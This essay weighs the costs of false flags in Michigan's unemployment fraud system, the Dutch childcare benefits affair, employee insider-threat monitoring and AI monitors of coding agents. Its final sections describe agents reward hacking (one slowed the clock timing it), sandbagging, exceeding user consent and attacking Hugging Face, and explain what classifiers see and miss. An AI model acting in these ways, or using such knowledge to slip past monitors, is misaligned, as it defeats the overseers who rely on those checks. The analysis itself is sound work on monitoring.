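Michelle Davison's case shows how little a second reviewer could add. The agency sent a questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice to the same address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she gave the agency her new address, a homeless shelter, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. An examiner found her guilty of fraud in January 2015, and his manager approved the decision. She won an appeal in 2017.

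Appeals were the last safeguard, but few people used them. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) quotes the agency's figures of 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed, so appeals resolved only about 7% of the two groups combined. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted two agency officials immunity from a lawsuit by four claimants. The court noted that the claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, but a right to appeal gives little protection to people who never read the notice.

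The state later re-examined the cases in which nobody had appealed. SBAM, a Michigan small business association, gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but that number is 85% of 40,195 cases, and some people had more than one case. Including the cases that investigators handled, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

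Most of the automatic fraud findings that federal officials checked had resulted from unreturned questionnaires. When the state re-examined its findings, it overturned every one that rested on a missing reply, whether or not the person had broken the rules. The 85% therefore overstates the share of people who were innocent. This probably accounts for some of the gap, so the gap does not show that investigators halved the error rate.

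The very high 44% is the more useful figure for judging human review. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, about halfway through the review of staff-handled cases, 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. The staff relied on the same misleading evidence as the software, so even a careful reviewer who trusted the wage figures would have reached the wrong answer.

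### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from the tax office. Between 2005 and 2019 the office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and told them to repay their allowances in full, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. Officials caused much of the harm without an algorithm, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm's failure.

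The algorithm was a risk model that the tax office introduced in 2013 to score applications for the allowance. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. The officials did not learn why a score was high, so they could not test the reason for the flag and had to search the whole file for a fault.

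Officials decided what to do about any fault they found. If a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office usually reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €400 might have to repay the full €12,000. The office also refused instalment plans to many parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and it kept a separate register of suspected fraudsters.

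Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents. In the best-known case, they suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it. Parents who went to court often lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment.

The accusations began eight years before the model was introduced, so it cannot have caused all of them, and there is no reliable count of how many of the accused parents it selected. The model sent some parents, disproportionately those without Dutch nationality, into a review that treated small faults as grounds for full repayment. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into that review, but the repayment rule would have been just as harsh for everyone still reviewed.

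### Compensation as a measure of the loss

Compensation gives a rough idea of how much a wrong decision harms the person. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists wages withheld, homes and cars lost, and credit checks that people were still failing years later. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over these losses. The settlement covered about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees, with larger payments to people who had suffered more.

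Those 3,200 were not typical of everyone wrongly accused, because the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022). The state had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds (State of Michigan, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Adding the settlement to these refunds and dividing by all 44,000 reversed findings gives about $930 per finding. This average includes many cases in which the state never collected anything, and it leaves out uncompensated distress.

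The Dutch government offered each recognised victim a flat €30,000, and parents with larger losses could claim more. The flat payment went to people who had lost very different amounts, so it reflects a political decision as well as the size of the loss. Redress has also been slow, and the government still had a minister dedicated to it in 2026.

At recent exchange rates, the three figures are roughly £700, £5,000 and £26,000. In the earlier Child Benefit example, a cleared case cost £104. The table assumes a wrong decision costs £5,000 and *e* is 1%, and shows the cost of 100 false flags with and without deference.

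| | *d* = 10% | *d* = 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10.9 × £5,000 = £54,500 | 1 × £5,000 = £5,000 |
| Cleared cases | 89.1 × £104 = £9,270 | 99 × £104 = £10,300 |
| Total | £63,770 | £15,300 |

On these assumptions, removing deference would save innocent people about £485 per false flag, enough to pay for several more hours of a reviewer's time. If a wrong decision cost only £700, the wrong decisions in the first column would cost £7,630 in total, less than the cleared cases. An agency should therefore work out what its wrong decisions cost people before it decides how much to spend on independent review, since wrongly refusing a £100 advance justifies less review than wrongly demanding €30,000.

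### Testing whether reviewers judge independently

An agency can measure how much reviewers defer to a flag by hiding it from them in a random half of flagged cases. If they confirm 30% of cases when they can see the flag and 22% when they can't, the flag is changing their decisions. The comparison does not show whether the extra confirmations are right, because some may be real cases that the reviewers would otherwise have missed. Reviewers who see only flagged cases may also guess that a case has a hidden flag. The DWP makes this harder by mixing randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones.

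The agency can measure how often reviewers are wrong by planting cases that it knows to be innocent, as Bono did with harmless emails. It could adapt old files that a thorough investigation has cleared, changing the names and details so that no real person receives a letter or loses a payment. Reviewers should get these files during normal work, since they may defer to the flag more when tired or hurried. The agency should show the flag on some planted files and hide it on others to measure *w* and *e* directly.

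Planting more files makes the estimate more precise. If reviewers wrongly confirm 11 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. With 44 out of 400, the range narrows to about 8% to 14%. The agency also needs to plant some known real cases, because otherwise reviewers who cleared everything would get a perfect score.

The agency can also compare flagged cases with similar unflagged ones. Suppose the system flags scores above 80, and reviewers also examine a random sample of cases that scored just below. Cases scoring 79 and 81 should be almost equally likely to involve wrongdoing. If reviewers confirm 12% of the cases just below the line and 30% just above it, they are probably responding to the flag. The comparison works only if the agency handles both groups the same way, with the same questions and time to reply. It also measures deference only near the threshold,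 so it would miss reviewers who judge borderline cases carefully but accept every very high score.

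## Counting the costs of insider-threat monitoring

Most of a benefits agency's flags end in a decision that someone can count, because the agency eventually has to pay or refuse the claim. But an employer who suspects a worker of planning to steal, leak or sabotage something can leave the matter open indefinitely. The worker may lose access to a system or miss a promotion without learning why, and the employer may not record either as a result of the flag.

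### How employers score their staff

*Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examines the documents that Microsoft and Forcepoint publish about their software for detecting insider threats. The software can log which files people open and copy, which websites they visit, what they write in emails and chats, and when they enter a building. It can also use personnel records such as performance reviews.

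The software uses these logs to calculate a risk score for each employee. Some indicators are specific acts, such as copying files to a removable drive. Others compare employees with their own past behaviour or with their colleagues, so an innocent change of routine can also raise the score. The software then ranks employees by risk and raises alerts (this field's term for flags) about those who look suspicious.

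Microsoft suggests paying particular attention to staff with poor reviews, recent demotions or upcoming dismissals. If such people do steal more often, the extra attention makes the flags more precise. But it also means two employees can do the same thing and only the one with the bad review comes under suspicion. Christl's study shows what employers can do with the software, but it does not measure how many use each feature or how often the flags are right.

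A security analyst usually reads the alert first and may refer it to investigators, personnel staff, lawyers or the employee's manager. The US Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) describes agencies that keep the analysts separate from criminal investigators. The analysts can then send a case to an employee assistance programme if the person seems to need help more than investigation.

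The US government runs a very large programme of this kind, called continuous vetting, for people with security clearances, which allow them to see classified information. It has largely replaced full reinvestigations every few years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of the programme and describes the process in *Continuous Vetting*. Automated checks of criminal, credit, travel and other records produce alerts. Staff decide whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing, investigators gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance. The agency is also trying out AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

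### How these flags differ from fraud flags

The most serious insider offences, such as spying, are extremely rare. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) draws on a study of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying over some 70 years, or about three a year. Convictions leave out spies who were never caught, but even if there were 300 a year among 4.4 million people with clearances, a detector that flagged just 1% of innocent people would wrongly flag about 44,000. Minor breaches, such as emailing a work file home, are much more common. A programme that counts those as successes will look far more accurate than it is at finding spies.

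Innocence is also harder to establish. A benefits investigator can check whether a claimant paid rent, but a security investigator who finds no theft has not shown that the employee isn't planning one. The investigator may therefore close the case without a finding, or never close it, and either way the employee is not cleared.

Employers often keep the flag secret so that a real thief will not destroy evidence. Secrecy is reasonable for a few days, but it prevents an innocent employee from giving an explanation that might settle the matter at once. Unlike someone whose benefit payments stop, the employee may not know that anything is wrong.

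A flag can also have serious consequences before anyone makes a decision. In September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Nobody had revoked these employees' clearances, so a count of revocations would miss them.

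### What the CERT data can show

Many researchers test their detectors on the CERT data, a set of artificial company logs released by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. Companies seldom share real logs, which are full of private information and rarely have a label for every thief. The CERT developers generated logons, emails, web visits and file copying for imaginary employees, then added scripted insiders. Researchers can compare two detectors fairly on this data because they know exactly which employees are the scripted insiders.

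Results on this dataset do not predict how a detector would perform in a real workplace. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious, so a detector's precision will be far higher on this data than in a workplace where such people are rare.

The behaviour is artificial too. One scripted insider starts working after hours, copies files to a removable drive and soon leaves the company. A detector can score well by recognising that script and still miss a thief who works normal hours. Real employees also have more innocent reasons for changing their habits, such as covering for a sick colleague, than the simulated ones do. A detector with a low false positive rate on this data may therefore have a much higher one in a real office.

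### Official figures on continuous vetting

The published figures on continuous vetting show that it finds new information about the people enrolled, but not how often its alerts are justified. *How security clearance reform makes all of government more efficient* (ClearanceJobs, 2024) reports that by June 2024 the government had received 54,000 alerts that year about matters nobody had reported to it. With 4.4 million people enrolled, that is about 12 alerts per 1,000 people.

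In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told the advisory committee that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. A low-risk alert can still be accurate, for example if it reports a small unpaid debt, and a high-risk rating, which about 10,000 alerts received, doesn't prove a threat. Reviews took 13 days on average, which implies that about 71,000 alerts were open on a typical day.

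In older figures from Hakamaa, who writes about security clearances, money problems accounted for 32% of alerts, drugs for 32% and criminal conduct for 27%. An alert about a real debt is accurate, but if the government is worried that the person might sell secrets, it is a false flag for almost everyone who owes money. The programme had about 1.1 million people enrolled, and 51 of them lost their eligibility for a clearance between May 2016 and December 2017. Hakamaa does not say how many people investigators examined and cleared.

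The backlog of investigations prompted by alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the vetting reforms. The supplement puts the total backlog at more than 152,000, but the council's main *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 121,000 for the same quarter.

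GAO, the US Congress's audit office, checked clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the data on continuous vetting was inaccurate or incomplete. The official figures are therefore a rough guide to the number of alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct remains unknown.

### The Commerce Department's investigators

The Investigations and Threat Management Service was a unit of about a dozen people in the US Commerce Department. It was supposed to protect the Commerce Secretary and the department's assets, but it also ran criminal investigations without proper legal authority. In 2014 it took on insider-threat detection. Its agents used keyword searches, government databases and a spreadsheet rather than AI risk scores. Their record is evidence of what can happen after someone is flagged, but it can't be used to judge how accurate modern software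 is.

Two inquiries in 2021 examined the unit. The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican minority staff conducted more than 100 interviews and relied heavily on whistleblowers. A team led by the Department of Commerce's own lawyers interviewed 47 people and reviewed case files.

Both inquiries found that the unit had searched staff emails for phrases in Mandarin. Some were the names of Chinese programmes that recruit foreign scientists, but others were ordinary, such as "funding support" and "thousand". The Senate staff concluded that the unit had targeted divisions with many Asian American employees. Whistleblowers also told the Senate staff that agents had to run ethnic surnames through secure databases.

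The department's team found no evidence of surname searches, or that bias had motivated any specific case. But the unit kept poor records, and some of the agents involved had left and declined interviews, so the finding is only weak reassurance and the whistleblowers' accounts are also hard to check.

The unit also investigated prominent employees, apparently to show that it could find threats. Whistleblowers said that agents wearing face masks and latex gloves picked locks to search offices. The Senate staff found that later reviews had largely rejected the unit's allegations. The department's team could find only two investigations that had led to criminal charges.

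In one well-known case, agents questioned Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, for seven hours. Chen said in a lawsuit that they had denied her a lawyer and ignored evidence in her favour. According to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*, the agents referred her to the FBI, which led to her arrest, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The unit seldom closed a case. It had about 1,945 open when the department's review began, including 54 full investigations. The review team estimated that the unit had worked on only 10 to 15% of its open cases since January 2020, and had not worked on at least a third of them since 2017. In August 2020, a supervisor in the unit wrote that cases at the first stage had gone an average of 690 days without any work or guidance.

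Around 60 to 65% of the 1,945 cases were at the first stage, and most of those concerned letters to the Secretary, not employees under suspicion. The unit had opened a case on a child who wrote with classmates to ask the department to protect a type of whale. Anyone using the 1,945 figure to estimate the cost to staff would first have to exclude the cases about letters.

Some employees' careers suffered even though nobody proved anything against them. The unit investigated a military veteran who had reported being harassed online by conspiracy groups, which delayed the transfer of the veteran's clearance by two years. A lawyer in the department came under investigation after an approved meeting with a foreign official, and nearly ten years later had not moved up another pay grade.

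If a promotion was worth $6,000 a year and the lawyer would otherwise have had an even chance of getting one, the expected loss over nine years without it would be $27,000. Comparing the lawyer with similar colleagues would give a better estimate of that chance.

The unit also investigated everyone in the department's intelligence office. The department paid those employees $1,179,154 for a combined 127 months in which they sat in conference rooms without any duties, or about $9,300 per person per month. Prosecutors declined all three cases the unit referred. The Senate staff considered the investigation baseless, while the department's team thought there had been reason to start it but not to continue it for four years. If the department's team is right, most of this cost came from prolonging the investigation rather than from opening it.

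The department decided in 2021 to close the unit and move its remaining work elsewhere.

### Employees who are never flagged

Monitoring covers everyone whose activity goes into the scores, including the great majority who are never flagged. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of how monitoring affects behaviour.

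Advisory Board (2022) reports that in a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored at work were much more likely to break workplace rules, for instance by taking unapproved breaks. Monitoring may lead to rule-breaking, or employers may monitor workplaces where people already break rules.

The second study deals with that problem better because it was an experiment. The researchers gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told some of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those employees were more likely to cheat than the others (reported in Mellor 2022). The researchers argue that people who feel watched also feel less in control of what they do, and so less responsible for it. They found that fair treatment by the employer can limit the effect.

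The experiment is reasonable evidence that monitoring can backfire, but not that it makes people steal secrets. Cheating on a short task is much less risky than taking files from an employer, and general surveillance may feel different from a security programme that staff rarely notice. The paper *Stripped of agency* (2023) is also about monitoring employees' performance, which many people experience every day.

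People may also change their behaviour because of false beliefs about monitoring. Many American troops think they will lose their clearances if they have mental health problems, which Winkie (2023) calls a myth in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*. Troops who believe the myth may avoid treatment, and no record of flags would include them.

Even a very small effect on each unflagged employee can add up to more than the harm to those flagged. Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff wrongly flags 100 people a year, who lose an average of $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. A loss of about $10 for each of the other 9,900 employees would roughly double that total. The employer could estimate the loss to unflagged staff by introducing monitoring in some departments before others and comparing resignations, sick leave and survey answers between them.

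### Treating staff well as an alternative

Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division recommends combining monitoring with what it calls positive deterrence. Osterritter's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) gives examples such as fair treatment, recognition for good work, respectful communication and support from supervisors. The idea is that employees who feel valued have less reason to harm their employer. Osterritter argues that monitoring and punishment alone can worsen the threat they are supposed to reduce.

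The same presentation describes a path that some insiders follow. A person with certain vulnerabilities comes under stress and starts behaving in worrying ways. The employer then responds badly, perhaps with a careless investigation or a summary dismissal, and the person does something harmful. If this is right, mishandling a flag could help cause the harm the employer feared.

Osterritter states that positive deterrence reduces misbehaviour but gives no effect sizes or study designs. Employers who treat staff well may also pay more or hire more carefully, so a simple comparison between companies would not isolate the effect of good treatment. But fair treatment also benefits innocent employees, so an employer gains something by trying it even if thefts do not fall.

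### What insiders cost, and whether monitoring stops them

The losses can be very large. Osterritter describes a contractor who posted a technology company's trade secrets, causing a loss of about $25 million, and a scientist who downloaded 38,000 documents worth $400 million before joining a competitor. The second figure is the value of the information, which may be much more than the company lost. Both are memorable cases chosen for a presentation, so they don't show how large the average theft is.

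Monitoring does catch some thieves. In another of Osterritter's cases, the IT department of a financial firm noticed unusual file transfers from an employee's computer. The firm investigated and found that he had been taking trading secrets. But an engineer carrying trade secrets valued at $600 million was caught only in a random search at an airport.

Lang cites a study in which 73% of the insiders who removed sensitive material used no technology to do so. Most often they hid it in a bag or their clothes, and 11 memorised it. Software that watches for file transfers would have missed those removals, though it might have detected some of the insiders opening files they had no reason to read. Lang also reports that in most incidents a colleague had noticed worrying behaviour but did not report it, or others mishandled the report. Colleagues may only recognise such behaviour as a warning afterwards,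 so this does not show they could have predicted the crime.

The best argument for continuous monitoring is that people change. All but one of the convicted spies in Lang's data seem to have joined the government without meaning to betray it, so checks at hiring could not have found them. Some also said they had seen the five-year gap between reinvestigations as a chance to misbehave. Agencies told GAO that the main benefit of the vetting reforms so far was up-to-date information about their staff. This benefit is plausible, but to know how many crimes monitoring prevents, agencies would need to compare similar workforces with and without it.

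Missed cases can include people who have already been flagged. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, reported an inspector general's findings about staff at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. DHS, which oversees the agency, denied that the employees had spent years in national security positions without proper vetting. More alerts would not help if nobody acts on existing concerns, although a concern does not prove that an employee did anything wrong.

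The missing numbers often come from vendors and their surveys, and need particular care. Lang repeats a claim that employees were 85% more likely to leak files than before the pandemic. But a company that starts logging more file transfers will find more leaks even if its staff behave as before. "Leak" may also include sending a harmless document to a personal account.

An employer can estimate how effective monitoring must be to justify its costs. Suppose the firm with 10,000 staff has a 2% chance each year of a $25 million theft, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If monitoring prevents one such theft in five, it saves $100,000 a year, which equals the losses of the 100 wrongly flagged employees and leaves nothing for the software or its operators. If it prevents three in five, it saves $300,000. The result depends mostly on the share of thefts prevented, and there is very little independent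 evidence of what that share is.

### What to record for each flag

The department's review team suggested judging an investigative unit by how many cases it closes, how long they take, how many allegations it substantiates and what action follows. Those measures would have shown the Commerce unit's backlog, but not the lawyer's stalled career. The template below, which uses an invented case, adds the effects on the employee.

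| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Engineer copied 4,000 design files to a removable drive; score 91, threshold 85 |
| Suspected wrong | Taking designs to a competitor |
| Scrutiny | Security staff read two weeks of email; a company lawyer approved the search in advance |
| Effects before any finding | No access to the design server for 12 days; move to a new project delayed by a month |
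| Who knew | Two analysts, the lawyer, the engineer's manager |
| What the employee learned | Heard about the flag on day 9; explained that a colleague had asked for a backup |
| Outcome | Cleared on day 12 |
| Time spent | 14 hours by security staff, 3 hours by the engineer |
| Later career | Pay, promotion and departure, checked after one and three years |

Security staff should write down what they suspect when they open a case. Otherwise they can search for theft, find only a rude email, and still record the flag as justified. They should also be able to record a case as "closed without a finding", because staff who have to choose between "confirmed" and "cleared" may leave doubtful cases open.

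The entry on what the employee learned also shows whether they had a chance to respond. Federal News Network reports that US agencies want employees to be able to appeal if an employer uses insider-threat information to discipline them or revoke a clearance. Such an appeal would not have helped the lawyer, who faced no formal decision. A record of lost access and delayed moves would at least give someone in that position something to challenge.

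Career effects only become visible across many cases. Suppose 8% of 200 employees who were flagged and then cleared are promoted within a year, compared with 12% of 200 similar colleagues who were never flagged. That is a difference of eight promotions, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance. To find out whether being flagged had held people back, an employer would need to combine several years of records or share results with other employers.

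## Counting the costs when one AI system flags another

A flag on an AI agent may be resolved in seconds, while a security team can leave a flag on an employee open for years. The agent also has no salary or promotion to lose. But one monitor can check millions of actions, and its flags interrupt work that people depend on, so small harms can add up.

### How a monitor checks an agent

A trusted monitor reads an untrusted agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look. A high score can block a single action, send the case to a person or stop the whole run.

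To block an action, the monitor has to check it before it happens. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can read files and edit code inside the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running shell commands or changing files elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

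This limited view can cause false flags. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks up the right job number before trying to cancel the job. The classifier is not given the search result, so it cannot tell a correct number from a guess. Anthropic accepts these false flags in return for better protection against attackers.

Other monitors read the transcript, the full record of what an agent did, after the run has finished. A false flag then interrupts nobody, though someone may have to investigate it. But any real damage has already happened by then.

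### Who pays for a false flag

A block first affects the user, who has to step in if the agent cannot find another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to requiring manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead, so someone who left it working overnight may find the job unfinished in the morning.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar limit. According to OpenAI's guide *Auto-review*, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. The user can also pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry, which is much faster than appealing against a benefits decision. By contrast, Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. If it wrongly blocks such an action, the user must leave auto mode or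 run the command themselves.

Users can also lose privacy, because a person who reviews a flag may read their code and messages along with the agent's actions. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI shows its reviewers only the interactions that appear problematic. This limits what reviewers see, but each false flag still exposes work that nobody needed to read.

Reviewing a flag takes time and computing. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript. A routine false flag should cost far less to review, because this attack was real and the team ran many analyses,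 but dismissing a suspicion about a large group of agents could still be expensive.

AI reviewers are cheaper than people but may do a worse job. *How good are slop-vestigators* (2026) tested AI models on the records of another group of agents and found that the best model covered at most 51% of the findings in a report by human researchers. OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the incident came from a company's internal use of its agents. An operator that saves money by having one model review another's flags should check what the reviewing model misses, especially if the same company made both models.

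A false flag may lead a developer to distrust or withdraw a sound model. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who noted that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, which slowed its own work. The problems in that case were real, but a false flag that led to the same decision would have caused the same delay without any benefit. Developers may also stop reading warnings that are often wrong. According to ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025), OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to make fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more faults, so that programmers would keep trusting it. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though they may have ignored some correct comments about minor faults.

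Some people would add the flagged system to this list. If an AI system has experiences or preferences that matter morally, retraining or withdrawing it because of a false flag could harm it, much as dismissal harms an innocent employee. Sceptics reply that there is no good evidence of such experiences and that a blocked command is only more text for the system to process. It is also unclear who would be harmed, since one model may run in thousands of separate sessions at once. Operators currently have no defensible way to put a figure on this harm. They can leave it out of the total but record how many models they retrained or withdrew because of false flags, so that someone can revise the total later.

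### False blocks in Claude Code

The classifier in auto mode works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and can overturn the flag. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

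The company also tested 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full pipeline missed 17%. With so few cases, the pipeline's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

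The table applies these rates to a million checked actions and assumes that 100 of them are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks but misses ten more dangerous actions. About 98% of the remaining blocks would still be false. If 1,000 of the million actions were dangerous, the share of correct blocks would rise to about 17%. The number of false blocks would stay at about 4,000, because nearly all of the actions are harmless either way.

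Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier, such as file reads. If they do, the false positive rate among checked actions is higher than 0.4%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Denials were 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of reviewed ones, so the denial rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because some of the seven denials may have been justified.

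Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate work, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were justified.

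Long sessions are more likely to reach the limits on repeated blocks. An agent that takes 5,000 checked actions in one session would be falsely blocked 20 times on average, enough to bring back manual approvals. It could reach the limit of three blocks in a row much sooner, because after a false block it may try a similar action and be blocked for the same reason.

The rates come from an early version of auto mode. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that wrote synthetic attacks to test it. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement doesn't include a new false positive rate, and a classifier that catches more attacks may also block more harmless actions.

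Auto mode should also be compared with the alternative, in which users approve actions themselves. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. It found such harm in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with user approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But in a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people also let dangerous commands through more often than the classifier did.

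### The price of a false block

The cost of the 4,000 false blocks can be estimated in the same way as the cost of a cleared benefits case. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The table assumes that false blocks in Claude Code split in the same proportion, and the costs it uses are also assumptions.

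| After the false block | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds another way | 2,286 | 5p of computing | £114 |
| Agent stops and asks the user | 1,714 | 5 minutes at £30 an hour | £4,285 |
| All false blocks | 4,000 | | £4,399 |

A false block costs £1.10 on average, compared with £104 for the cleared Child Benefit claimant in the earlier example. If the classifier also stops 83 dangerous actions, the damage it prevents covers the cost of its false blocks as long as those actions would have caused an average of at least £53 of damage each. Deleting a live database could easily cost more than that, while deleting an old copy of some code might cost nothing.

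As with benefits, a few severe cases could change the total. If one false block in 100 ended an overnight run, and each lost night cost the user £100, the total would rise by £4,000 and nearly double. An operator should therefore record how many runs ended early as well as how many actions the classifier blocked.

### AI auditors that read whole transcripts

In October 2025, METR released a dataset called MALT to test how well AI monitors can find misconduct in transcripts. It contains 10,919 runs in which agents worked on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of these by hand, and METR measured the monitors' accuracy only on those runs.

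The monitors looked for two kinds of misconduct. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, slowed down the clock that measured it. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR used 5% because that was about as many false flags as its staff could handle during an evaluation.

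The sandbagging figure is weaker evidence about real agents. METR found no severe sandbagging that arose naturally, so it told models to sandbag and then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from their reasoning. A real agent hiding its abilities might be much less obvious.

Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Some of the rise in reward hacking detection from 87% may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test rather than from the newer models. GPT-5 was the best monitor in METR's original test, and OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* (2026), a news summary of Hall and Thompson's study, puts GPT-5's detection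 rate for reward hacking at 98%.

OpenTools also gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With a 5% false positive rate and nearly perfect detection, that ratio would arise if about 3% of transcripts contained misconduct.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors raise too many false alarms to be suitable when an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An operator can correct such an estimate for the auditor's errors without examining every flagged run. If *q* is the share of runs flagged, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the detection rate, the share with real misconduct is (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For example, if an auditor with METR's rates for reward hacking flags 6.55% of runs, the estimate is (6.55 − 5) / (87 − 5), or 1.9%.

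This estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply that 3.1% of runs contained misconduct. If it were 6%, they would imply only 0.7%. The operator therefore needs a large sample of runs that people have confirmed to be free of misconduct before it can rely on the estimate.

The false positive rate also varies greatly between monitors. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same instructions and counted any suspicion score of at least 50 out of 100 as a flag. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of innocent responses, while GPT-5 Nano, which gave higher scores in general, wrongly flagged 35.3%. An operator that switches to a smaller monitor because it is cheaper or easier to trust could multiply its false flags.

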